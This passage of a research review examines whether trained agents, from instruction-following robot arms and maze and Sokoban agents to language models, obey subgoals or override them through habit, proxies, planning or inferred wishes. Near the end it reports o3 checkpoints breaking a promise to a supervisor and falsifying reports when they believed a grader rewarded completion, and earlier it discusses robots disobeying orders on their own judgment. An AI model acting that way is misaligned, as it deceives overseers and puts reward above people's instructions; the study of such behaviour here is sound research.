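The most developed controls for competence come from work on robot arms that follow written instructions. These policies learn by imitating demonstrations, so an instruction can conflict with a habit (the task that demonstrators always performed in that scene) but not with a trained reward. The results therefore show how to separate habit from inability, but not how much reward an agent would give up to obey.

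*When Vision Overrides Language* introduces LIBERO-CF, a set of 50 tasks built on the scenes of LIBERO, a standard collection of simulated tasks for robot arms. Each task pairs a familiar scene with a new instruction that is feasible there, such as picking up an object that was only background in training. Some tasks have several steps, and some involve objects that did not appear in the policy's LIBERO training. The researchers run 50 trials per task and record whether the gripper touches the named object, which they call grounding, and whether the robot completes the task. They score the same trials against both the instruction ("faithful") and the scene's training task ("biased").

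| Policy | Touches the object of the new task | Completes the new task | Touches the object of the trained task | Completes the trained task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| $\pi_0$ | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 56.1% | 39.3% |

After an unfamiliar instruction, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the old task in 60.9% of trials and the new one in 13.2%, so the robots weren't simply moving aimlessly. This doesn't show that the model could do the new task, since it had practised one set of movements in that scene and may never have learned the other. The rates of touching each object can also overlap, because a gripper can touch both in one trial.

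### What the scene alone can tell a robot

The researchers also removed the instructions from the original LIBERO tasks. Average success fell from 96.9% to 51.7% for $\pi_{0.5}$, from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 94.2% to 18.5% for $\pi_0$. The rates without instructions are baselines for the trained tasks, and two of the three are high. On LIBERO-Goal, where many tasks share one scene, $\pi_{0.5}$ dropped to 10.2%.

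Part of the drop could be a reaction to the blank instruction itself. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) found in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* that an empty instruction strongly changed the actions predicted by $\pi_{0.5}$ and another robot policy, GR00T N1.7, while naming objects that weren't in the scene had comparatively little effect.

*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by training a policy on images alone. The table compares that policy with one of the same design trained on both images and instructions.

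| Test | Images only | Images and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO-Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO-Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 44.6% | 47.8% |

On most of these tests, a robot policy trained without instructions does nearly as well as one trained with them. SimplerEnv, a set of simulated scenes that look different from the training data, is an exception. There, the policy trained on images alone succeeded in almost no trials, while the matching policy trained with instructions succeeded in 55.2%.

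Lian and colleagues explain the pattern with an inequality. Let $v$ be what the robot sees, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. The information that the instruction and the action share, once the scene is known, has an upper limit:

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. If ten instructions are equally likely in a scene, it is about 3.3 bits. If every scene comes with one instruction, it is zero, and the instruction can't help the policy predict the demonstrated action. A policy trained this way has had no practice at new tasks in the scene and no reason to learn to use the instruction. Either the lack of practice or ignoring the instruction would produce the failures in LIBERO-CF, but only the lack of practice would make the policy unable to carry out the new task.

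### Removing the object of the trained task

To separate these explanations, the LIBERO-CF researchers took the 15 tasks that involve background objects and removed the trained task's object from each scene, leaving the instructions unchanged.

| Policy | Touches the named object, before → after | Completes the new task, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8% → 31.9% | 1.1% → 14.4% |
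| $\pi_0$ | 70.9% → 92.7% | 34.4% → 51.1% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 39.3% → 68.5% | 24.4% → 54.4% |
| Average | 39.0% → 64.4% | 20.0% → 40.0% |

Removing the rival object doubled the robots' average success rate, from 20% to 40%, without any extra training. By the same reasoning as for the grid, the robots could have completed the task without the rival object in 20 to 40 of every 80 failed trials. They would have failed the other 40 to 60 either way, so the rival object explains at most half of the failures.

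The touching rates help to interpret the remaining failures. With the trained object gone, the robots failed in 60 out of 100 trials. In about 24 of these they touched the right object but didn't finish, which suggests trouble handling it, although a touch can be accidental. In the other 36 or so they never touched it. They may not have recognised it or been able to reach it, or they may have reached out of habit for the place where the trained object used to be.

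The mix of failures differs between policies. $\pi_0$ touched the named object in 92.7% of trials, so most of its remaining failures came after it had reached the right object. OpenVLA-OFT touched the named object in only 31.9%, so even with the rival object removed, the trials showed little about whether it could handle the new objects.

Removing an object also changes the scene in other ways. It can clear a path for the arm, and it leaves fewer objects for the gripper to touch by accident. The scene also looks less like the one the robot associates with its old task, which could weaken the habit or make the robot perform worse. Removing an irrelevant object of similar size instead would show how much of the gain comes from less clutter. Running the robot in the altered scene without an instruction would show how often it picks the named object anyway.

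### Strengthening the instruction

The same researchers tried another approach, which leaves the scene alone. Their method, Counterfactual Action Guidance, calculates what the policy would do with the instruction and without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}})$$

With $\omega = 1$, the result is the policy's ordinary action. For $\pi_{0.5}$, $\omega$ was 1.5. The simplest version needs no further training, so it can't add a skill, yet it raised success on the new tasks from 13.2% to 16.8%. A version that takes $a_{\text{without}}$ from a separate network trained only on images raised it to 21.7%. Some of the original failures therefore happened because the instruction had too little influence on the action. Tasks that still fail aren't necessarily beyond the robot's ability, because if the instruction makes no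 difference to the action, the method has no effect to amplify.

Training with blanks, by contrast, lowered success. When the researchers fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ with instructions randomly left out and used it for both halves of the formula, the success rate on the background-object tasks was 3.7%, compared with 24.4% for the ordinary policy. Including blank subgoals in training to get a clean baseline may therefore weaken the response that the experimenter wants to measure.

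In tests on a real robot arm, failures to choose the instructed task occurred separately from failures to carry it out. For each scene, the researchers gave the $\pi_{0.5}$ model 20 demonstrations of one task and one demonstration of each alternative, then ran 10 trials per instruction.

| Instruction | Tried the named task | Completed it | Did the trained task instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the left cup | 2 | 1 | 8 |
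| Pick up the right cup | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Pick up the Pringles | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Put the cup in the basket | 10 | 2 | 0 |

The cups were identical and stood side by side, and the robot picked up the middle one in all 15 trials where it reached for it. It could evidently lift such a cup, so most of its failures look like habit, although reaching to the side may have been harder. With the basket, the robot attempted the right task every time but usually failed to complete it. Ten trials per instruction are too few for precise rates, but the two patterns are very different.

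A third pattern appeared when the robot had learned to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When told to put only the apple there, it added the banana in 8 of 10 trials. It was able to place the apple, because it did so each time before adding the banana.

The researchers also gave the policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, different numbers of demonstrations of four new tasks (the left cup, the right cup, and putting a cup on a plate or in a basket), which works much like a brief retraining. It completed 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations, 8 with one demonstration of each task, and 22 with two. Two examples are unlikely to teach a policy to grip a cup, so it must have had much of the skill already. But the demonstrations also show it where to reach, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to ability that habit had kept it from using.

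With no demonstrations, exaggerating the instruction raised success on the plate task from 3 trials in 10 to 8 in 10, but success on the other three tasks stayed at 0. The plate task was therefore mostly within the robot's ability. On the other three, the robot may have lacked the skill, or the instruction may have had no influence.

### Training on alternative instructions

*CAST* changes the training data so that the scene no longer determines the task. A vision-language model generates alternatives to what the robot did in recorded runs, such as putting the corn on the plate instead of in the pot. A second model generates matching actions. The researchers added about 500,000 alternative instructions and actions to 60,000 recorded runs with a robot arm. They then compared a policy trained on the enlarged data with a standard one on six tasks, each with and without distracting objects.

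Without distractors, the standard policy succeeded in 32 of 60 trials and the new one in 35. With distractors, the standard policy fell to 19, while the new one stayed at 35 according to the reported totals. (The new policy's results for the separate tasks add up to 32, which would still be well ahead.) Since the two policies did about equally well without distractors, the new one's advantage with distractors probably comes from choosing the right object rather than from better handling.

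The results for the separate tasks are less consistent. When distractors were present, the standard policy's success at putting a mushroom in a pot fell from 8 trials in 10 to none, but its success at putting the mushroom on a plate rose from 3 to 8. Distractors shouldn't make a task easier for a robot that follows its instructions. Perhaps this policy tended to put things on the plate when distractors were present, in which case those 8 successes are no better evidence of obedience than a visit to cell A. The policy also often wavered between two plausible actions, so in some failures it did neither the right task nor a clear alternative.

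### Eliminating explanations in turn

*ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve robot policies, all trained on the same collection of simulated tasks, in new scenes that reuse its objects and skills. In the eleven scenes where the main problem was choosing the right object, the robot moved a wrong object by at least 5 centimetres in 84.6% of failed runs. The robot could therefore do something in most of these failures, but this doesn't show whether it had used the instruction.

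They then ran ten of the policies repeatedly from identical starting states, naming a different object each time. The policies followed every instruction in only 3.9% of the 1,000 states. Choosing objects at random would succeed in 16%. The policies did worse because a robot that always prefers the same object can never follow all the instructions for a state. An agent built on GPT-6 succeeded in 88%, so the instructions were clear and the tasks possible. Another agent's success doesn't show that the policies had the necessary skills, so Li and colleagues also tested them on the original tasks that had taught those skills. They conclude that missing skills don't explain the failures. The policies also failed to follow changed instructions in unmodified training scenes, so the new surroundings weren't the cause either.

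In a further test, another agent chose the target and the policy only had to carry out the movement. This partly restored instruction-following. Li and colleagues excluded two policies from their conclusions about instructions. One takes task names instead of sentences, and the other, $\pi_0$, almost never completed even the tasks it had trained on. An agent that almost never completes its training tasks belongs in the last row of the table of verdicts, regardless of which objects it moves.

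The policy may also have failed to take in the new instruction. Jiang and colleagues asked four policies for a different object in a familiar scene. The object was visible, within reach, and present elsewhere in the training data. The policies went for the old object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. Yet a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to a network's internal activity, could identify the requested object with high accuracy, so the network had registered the instruction even though it seldom determined which object the arm went to.

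## Redirecting a maze agent from inside its network

An experimenter with access to a network's internals can change its *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way from an observation to an action, instead of giving it an instruction. This makes it possible to give a subgoal to a policy that has no input for one.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, redirected a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The agent is a mouse that starts in the bottom left corner of a maze and earns a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode. It receives a small picture of the whole maze and can move in four directions or stay still. In training, the cheese was always within the 5×5 squares in the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes goes to the corner,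 which had become a proxy goal. In a few mazes it reaches neither.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with smaller and larger blocks. Larger blocks made the agents better at finding cheese in the rest of the maze, but the agents still used location as a proxy until the block was quite large.

### When the agent goes for the cheese

Mini and colleagues first ran the agent without interfering in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the training block and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A formula using three distances was right 82.4% of the time on mazes held back from the fitting, with over a third fewer errors.

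The three distances were the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. The agent was less likely to go to the cheese as each of them grew. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Leaving it out lowered the accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than a point.

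An agent that maximised its return would consider the number of steps to the cheese but ignore the straight-line distance, since it can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent is drawn to cheese partly because it looks close. Their evidence is mixed. When they fitted the same formula to 13 agents trained with different blocks, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese had no weight in three and the opposite effect in one. Increases in the other two distances made all 13 agents less likely to seek the cheese.

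### Eleven grids that follow the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16×16 numbers, called channels. Positions in a channel correspond to positions in the maze, so a high number in the top left of a channel can mark something in the top left of the maze. Mini and colleagues compared the channels by eye for the same maze with the cheese in different places, and found that the high numbers in eleven channels moved with the cheese.

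To check this, they recorded the eleven channels in one maze and substituted them into the network while the agent stood at the fork in another. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, a substitute from a maze with cheese in the same place should make no difference. Across 200 mazes, such substitutes changed the agent's most probable action in 11% of cases, while substitutes from mazes with the cheese somewhere else changed it in 40%. With the 11% as a baseline, the cheese's position accounts for about 29 percentage points. Because the baseline is above zero, the channels must also carry something else that affects the agent's choices.

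A second version of the test measured the average change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes, and added a control.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven that follow the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven others, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's position made a difference only in the channels that seemed to follow it. But about 70% of the change in those channels occurred even when the cheese was in the same place. Mini and colleagues call the result somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels encoded position alone. This measure probably understates the role of position, because most squares aren't forks, and the agent's choice matters little at those squares.

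### Editing one activation

An experimenter who wants to send the agent to a particular square first finds the matching cell in channel 55, one of the eleven, by scaling the square's coordinates from the maze's 25×25 grid to the channel's 16×16 grid. The network processes the picture of the maze as usual up to the middle layer, where a program sets the matching cell to +5.5 and leaves the other 32,767 activations unchanged. The rest of the network turns the result into action probabilities, and the agent takes a step. The program repeats the edit each time the network chooses an action.

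The agent often goes to the matching place. In three of Mini and colleagues' example mazes, it does so even though there is real cheese elsewhere. In a fourth, it doesn't go to the chosen square. The researchers picked +5.5 by trying a range of values in one maze.

To measure the effect over whole mazes, they used the *normalised path probability*. For a target $t$ steps from the start, it is

$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

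where $a_i$ is the action that keeps the agent on the shortest route from state $s_i$. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct actions. If a route has two steps and the agent takes the first correctly with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the score is its square root, 0.6. Taking the root stops distant squares from scoring low just because their routes have more steps.

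The definition relies on a single shortest route, which these mazes have because they contain no loops. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds the environment with randomly placed blocks of wall, which can leave several equally short routes. The best possible policy may take any of them, so a score that counted only one route would be too low.

On 13×13 mazes, the score averaged 0.647 over all open squares when the program edited channel 55 alone, and 0.695 when it set one activation to +1.0 in each of the eleven channels. These are not success rates. An agent that took each step of a 20-step route correctly with probability 0.695 would complete the route without a mistake less than once in a thousand attempts.

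The score can also hide a single decisive wrong turn. Suppose the agent has a 0.99 probability of taking each of 19 steps correctly, but only a 0.01 probability of taking the correct branch at the one fork, which is the remaining step of the 20. Its score is 0.79, higher than either average, although it has less than a 1% chance of walking straight to the target. The probability at the fork is more informative for a subgoal test, because going to the subgoal and going to the corner require different actions there.

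### Comparing with the unmodified agent

Some squares score high without any edit. The unmodified agent tends to head from the bottom left to the top right, so the squares near that route have the highest scores on its map. The averages of 0.647 and 0.695 include those squares, so they don't show how much the edits added.

Mini and colleagues therefore divided the edited agent's score by the unmodified agent's, this time editing the seven most effective channels in 100 mazes. On average, the ratio was above 1 at every distance from the corner route, so the edits helped even with squares that the agent would rarely visit. Ratios make gains from a low baseline look larger, though. A gain of 0.1 gives a ratio of 1.5 from a baseline of 0.2, but only 1.125 from a baseline of 0.8.

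The edited agent's score itself fell as the target got farther from the corner route. Mini and colleagues had removed the cheese from these mazes to make the results less variable, so the longer detour to a distant target lost the agent no reward. The decline could come from habit, since the unmodified agent's score also tends to fall with distance from the route, or from a lack of practice in the outlying parts of the maze. An agent that obeys less when obeying loses it more reward would show a similar decline.

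Moving the real cheese helps separate these explanations. When Mini and colleagues put cheese on the target square and left the network alone, the scores were higher than with any of their edits. This competence control shows that at least part of the shortfall under the edits came from incomplete control over the network. It doesn't establish the limit of the agent's ability, because an agent that ignores distant cheese may still be able to reach it.

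Mini and colleagues infer that their edits missed other parts of the network that also track the cheese. Consistent with this, editing several channels worked better than editing one, even when they made the single edit larger. A single high activation may also poorly imitate the pattern that real cheese produces.

### A subgoal or a false report?

The eleven channels seem to register where the cheese is, so an edit that puts a high value in the wrong place may mislead the agent about the cheese's position rather than instruct it to visit a square. This is an extreme version of the problem with subgoals that work as hints about reward.

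Another experiment supports this interpretation. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activations at the start of a maze with cheese and again with the cheese removed, and called the difference the "cheese vector". When they subtracted it from the activations as the agent moved, the agent often behaved as if the cheese were not there. The same vector worked in other mazes if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. Adding the vector did not make the agent more likely to go for the cheese. If the vector set how strongly cheese attracts the agent, adding it would probably have strengthened the attraction, unless the attraction was already as strong as it could be.

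A similar vector for the corner showed the opposite pattern. Adding it made the agent more likely to head for the top right, but subtracting it didn't make the agent less likely to. The experimenters could therefore weaken the pull of the cheese and strengthen the pull of the corner, separately or together, but they couldn't strengthen the pull of the cheese or weaken the pull of the corner.

In the examples where the agent walked past real cheese to the edited square, it followed the inserted target even though doing so kept it from a reward of 10. But if the network was treating the edited square as the location of the cheese, the agent was heading for cheese as usual, only with the wrong location. The examples also don't show how often the agent passes up real cheese in this way.

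A conflict probe for this agent would leave the real cheese in the corner and edit the network to insert a target some way off the route. The program would stop making the edit when the agent reached the target, so that the agent could go on to the cheese. The experimenter would repeat this with targets at several distances and compare the results with runs that used an equally large edit to an unrelated channel. Even then, the agent might go to the target first because its network represented two pieces of cheese.

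### Checking whether a probe has found a goal

The usual way to look for a goal inside a network is to train a linear probe to predict it from the activations. A successful prediction doesn't prove that the network represents the goal, because the goal may be obvious from what the agent observes. If a mouse is standing next to cheese, a probe could predict where it will go from the picture alone. A probe baseline checks for this by training a second probe on the raw observation instead of the activations.

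In a small study, researchers trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The network had about 5 million adjustable weights. Probes on its activations predicted the agent's likely goals accurately, but probes on the raw observations did just as well, so this accuracy was not evidence that the network had computed the goals itself. Adding the patterns that the probes had learned to the activations also failed to make the agent pursue other goals. The study therefore could not test whether the agent would follow an inserted plan that reduced its reward.

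The same researchers had more success changing the agent's weights. They retrained copies of the agent on other rewards, such as one for killing cows, and transplanted between 500 and 50,000 of the changed weights into the original. The original then did as well on the new task as the retrained copy. But those weights came from training that rewarded the new task, so the transplant changed the policy under test and doesn't show whether the original policy would follow a subgoal that reduces its reward.

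### An agent with several targets

A more recent experiment used a maze agent that had learned to collect blue, green and red keys, in that order, to unlock the way to a gem. In a test maze with no locks, it could go straight to the gem, but it went for the blue key about 93% of the time, so it was already giving up reward before any intervention. When the experimenters added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it went for the green key 94% of the time.

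The green key was no more useful than the blue one in this maze, and the positions varied, so the edit replaced one unnecessary trip with another. This result shows that an edit can overcome a strong habit, but not that the agent will follow an edit that makes it worse off. The gem would have been the better target, but redirecting the agent to it was harder. Edits to the layer that worked well for the green key sent the agent to the gem at most 3% of the time, and the best result from any layer was 50%.

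### Longer plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network that passes information through its layers several times before each move. For each square, they fitted probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Here the probes on the network's activations did far better than probes on the raw board, so the network had computed something about its future moves that simple probes couldn't get from the board.

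Bush and colleagues then used the probes to make the agent follow a worse plan. They ran it on 200 levels where it could walk a short route or a long one, and 200 where it could push a box along a short route or a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They added the pattern for "the agent will never step here" or "no box will leave here" on each square of the short route, and the pattern for the direction that led along the long route at its start. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent solved the level by the long route, both with these edits and with random patterns of about the same size.

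| Layer edited | Long walk: probe / random pattern | Long push: probe / random pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% / 33.7% | 56.2% / 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% / 29.8% | 72.7% / 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% / 27.8% | 80.6% / 4.1% |

Subtracting the random-pattern results leaves 60 to 71 points for the walk and 25 to 77 for the push. The effects of the random patterns varied greatly. Perhaps some of them disturbed the short route enough to make the agent avoid it, in which case the agent would have been straying rather than following the inserted plan.

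The agent followed a longer plan and still solved the puzzle. The program stopped pushing the agent towards the long route once the agent had set off along it, but kept suppressing the short route at every step. The experiment therefore doesn't show which plan the agent would follow if the short route weren't suppressed.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, tested this with another network of the same design. They found they could read its plans from certain channels without a probe. A high value on a square means the agent will move, or push a box, from there in the channel's direction. Changing these values made the agent take a different action in 88.1% of cases.

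The network builds a plan outwards from the boxes and the targets, adding a square at a time until the two ends meet. If two plans need different directions on the same square, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues made two plans compete in a level where a box could reach its target by a route of 13 squares or one of 7. They wrote most of both routes into the network's starting state, with each route ending two squares short of the target. The network completed both, and the agent chose the 13-square route. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter route two squares short, the agent chose the shorter one.

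So the network can keep an inserted plan even when a better one is still available. The outcome depended on how soon each route reached the target and how strong its activation was when it got there. Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every step, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that a route's activations don't weaken as the route gets longer. The agent usually takes short routes because the network finishes them first. The experimenters removed that advantage by writing in most of the long route.

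This makes the result weak evidence that the agent would give up reward to follow a subgoal. The comparison inside the network didn't include the lost reward, and a difference of one square was enough to reverse the outcome. The result also comes from a single hand-built level, although Taufeeque and colleagues found the same planning machinery in four other networks they trained separately.

The network is less likely to keep a plan that can't work. When part of a planned route runs into a wall, the network produces negative activations there, which spread back along the route and erase it. Taufeeque and colleagues prevented this by forcing the activations near a wall to be positive, and the network then planned a route straight through the wall.

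The longer route in the contest was feasible, and its six extra pushes reduced the agent's reward by only about 0.6, compared with the 10 it earned for finishing a level. A stronger test would insert a plan that pushes the box into a corner away from its target. Every push would be legal, but the agent could never get the box out again, so following the plan would lose it the reward for finishing.

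## Whether overriding a subgoal shows that the agent represents its reward

Suppose the example agent reaches C when nothing competes with it and goes to B when told to, but walks straight to G when told to visit C. This override doesn't establish that the agent represents its reward. To represent it, the policy would need an internal quantity that stands for how much reward an outcome brings, and changing that quantity would have to change what the agent does. Robot arms trained by imitation also override instructions, and their training had no reward to represent.

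### Five explanations for the same override

An agent that overrides the subgoal and goes to G might be *planning*, which means its policy contains an estimate of the reward at G, compares the two routes, and picks the one that earns more. It might instead be following a *habit*, an action stored for each situation with no record of what it leads to, or heading for a *proxy*, as the maze agent often headed for the top right corner. The subgoal might also be a *weak input*, with too little influence to change the route. This would explain why the instruction failed but not why the agent goes to G, so it can be true alongside any of the other explanations.

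The remaining explanation is *inference*. The agent treats the order as evidence of what the person wants and concludes that the person really wants G. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, analyse a robot of this kind. The person knows what they want but sometimes gives a bad order. The probability of ordering action $a$ is proportional to

$$e^{Q(a)/\beta}$$

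where $Q(a)$ is how good the action is for the person and $\beta$ is how error-prone the person is. With $\beta$ near 0 the person always gives the best order, and with a very large $\beta$ the orders are random. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that makes the best use of past orders to estimate the person's preferences does at least as well, on average, as one that follows every order. The two do equally well only if the person never makes a mistake. To gain anything over a blindly obedient robot, though, it has to disobey sometimes.

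On the example grid, suppose the agent starts out 99% sure that the person just wants G reached quickly. Such a person names C by mistake 5% of the time, while a person who wants C visited always names it. After one order to visit C, the probability that it was a mistake is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.05}{0.99 \times 0.05 + 0.01} = 83\%$$

If a person who wants C visited gets nothing from a trip that skips it, going straight to G is worth 0.36 to the person on average, and going through C is worth 0.28, so the agent overrides the order for the person's benefit. The agent may represent a reward, but that reward is its estimate of what the person wants, which can differ from the reward it was trained on.

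An agent that overrides a subgoal can also be wrong about what the person wants. When Milli and colleagues gave a robot a model that lacked some of the features the person cared about, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. For example, the person may want a temperature reading from C, while the agent's model of people covers only how soon they want G reached.

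### Why repeating the test doesn't help

An observation $o$ favours one explanation over another only if it is more probable under one of them:

$$\frac{P(E_1 \mid o)}{P(E_2 \mid o)} = \frac{P(o \mid E_1)}{P(o \mid E_2)} \times \frac{P(E_1)}{P(E_2)}$$

If the agent would override C with probability 0.9 whether it plans or acts from habit, the first fraction on the right is 1. The odds then stay the same however many times the experimenter runs the test, as they do with repeated visits to A.

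The experimenter needs a layout where the explanations predict different paths. Suppose that in training the goal cell always had both a flag and a green floor, and the reward depended on the flag. For the test, the experimenter moves the flag and its reward to (2,6), marked F below, and the green floor to (6,2), marked g. The old goal cell, marked x, is now empty.

```
row 6   C  .  F  .  .  .  .
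row 5   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
row 4   .  .  .  .  x  .  .
row 3   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
row 2   .  .  .  .  .  .  g
row 1   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
row 0   S  .  .  .  .  .  .
col     0  1  2  3  4  5  6
```

All three places are eight steps from the start, so a preference for the nearest one can't explain which the agent chooses. C is now on a shortest route to the flag, so visiting it no longer reduces the agent's reward. The experimenter names C again. An agent that runs on habit still heads for (4,4), where there is nothing, and one that seeks green floors goes to (6,2). An agent that seeks the flag but has a weak subgoal input will reach the flag at (2,6), but seldom through C, because only one of the 28 shortest routes passes through it. Neither a planner nor an agent that infers the person's wishes has a reason to refuse C any more.

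The invented probabilities below put rough numbers on these predictions.

| Explanation | Overrides C in the old layout | Walks to (4,4) in the new layout | Goes through C to the flag in the new layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Habit | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Proxy (green floor) | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Weak input | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Inference | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.80 |

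If all five explanations start at a probability of 20%, they stay there after any number of overrides in the old layout. One walk to (4,4) in the new layout raises habit to 92%, whereas one trip through C to the flag raises planning and inference to 47% each.

Repeating the order could distinguish an agent that infers the person's wishes from a planner that maximizes only its own reward. If the person's mistakes are independent, a second order to visit C lowers the probability of a mistake from 83% to 20%, so the first agent should now go there even in the old layout. The planner should still refuse. For this test, the agent must receive both orders, and its training must have given it some basis for judging how often people are wrong.

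A walk to (4,4) isn't quite proof of habit either, because if the goal was there in every training episode, the policy might represent the reward but treat its location as fixed. To check, the experimenter can put the goal back at (4,4) and block the usual path at (4,2). An agent that has stored "go up" for the cell below the obstacle will keep walking into the obstacle, while one that heads for a remembered place should go around it.

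### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists faced the same problem with rats. A rat may press a lever because it expects food, or because past rewards have made pressing automatic. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* calls the first a goal-directed action, which the animal performs with the goal in memory, and the second a habit.

To test whether rats press a lever for its outcome or out of habit, Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Away from the lever, they then paired the pellets with an injection that made the rats ill, until the rats ate fewer of them. In tests of this kind, the animals get the lever back but no food, because a rat that presses, gets a pellet and feels sick can learn from that to stop, even if it began out of habit.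 As *Investigating habits* explains, a rat whose pressing depends on the outcome should press less, and a rat that presses out of habit should carry on. Animals with moderate training do press less.

With much more training, animals often keep pressing for food they no longer want, according to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*. But *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that in many studies actions did not become habitual even after extensive training.

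An animal might also keep pressing because the devaluation failed. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats kept pressing the lever after the treatment but went to the food tray less often than untreated rats. The treatment had clearly lowered the food's value, so habit better explained the pressing. A recent experiment, *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, controls for fullness. Before the test, the mice drank their fill of either the flavour they had earned by pressing or a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the earned flavour than after the other.

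Switching off the reward wouldn't affect a fixed policy, so to run the same test on a grid, the experimenter has to teach the agent that G has become bad without letting it practise the route. One way is to start the agent in the cells next to G, penalise it for entering G, and let it learn from this for a while. The experimenter then fixes the policy and starts the agent at (0,0).

If the agent stores a separate value for each action in each cell, the extra training changes only the values next to G, so the agent will still set off to the right as usual and turn away only when it is next to G. A planner that records the reward in each cell has no reason to set off for G. It should also stop refusing to go to C when the experimenter names it, because the trip no longer delays a reward.

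This contrast is less clear in a neural network, which uses the same adjustable numbers for every cell. Training near G can therefore change what the agent does at the start, even if the agent doesn't plan. Giving a copy of the agent the same penalties at (6,0) shows how much change to expect from the training itself. Devaluation also can't separate reward from a proxy. If the agent seeks green floors, a few penalties on the green cell will make green floors less attractive, so the experimenter still needs the layout where the flag and the green floor are in different places.

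### Changing what a language model believes about its reward

Text can change what a language model believes about its reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this to test OpenAI's o3 at several checkpoints (versions saved during training), none of which had been through safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set swaps the two preferences. Each copy was then given a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

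| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. Neither a fixed habit nor a weak instruction would explain this. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model had to falsify reports to succeed.

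The documents describe two authorities, the grader and the leadership, to test the inference explanation. A model that learns only that the grader likes something may conclude that users or developers like it too, and do it for their sake. Højmark and colleagues saw this happen in early trials. When the grader and the leadership want opposite things, a model that serves the leadership should shift away from what the grader wants.

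They also tried the method on models trained to please the grader, users or leadership. It usually identified whom the model had been trained to please, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. Fine-tuning may also change more than the intended belief. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents greatly reduced the rate of broken promises, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent. Because the method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked, finding no difference in a new model might only mean that the documents had failed.

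Longer training often makes rats less sensitive to the value of the outcome, but it made this model more sensitive to what it believed was rewarded. The amount of training is therefore a poor guide to which explanation is right, and the test is worth running at several points in training.

### Sensitivity to cost or to distance?

If an agent obeys less as the loss of reward grows, that doesn't by itself show that it weighs reward. On the example grid, a larger loss always means a longer trip, and an agent could avoid long trips without representing how much reward it would lose. This is a real possibility, since the maze agent responded to straight-line distance, which has no effect on its return, and one of the Sokoban networks usually took short routes because it finished planning them first.

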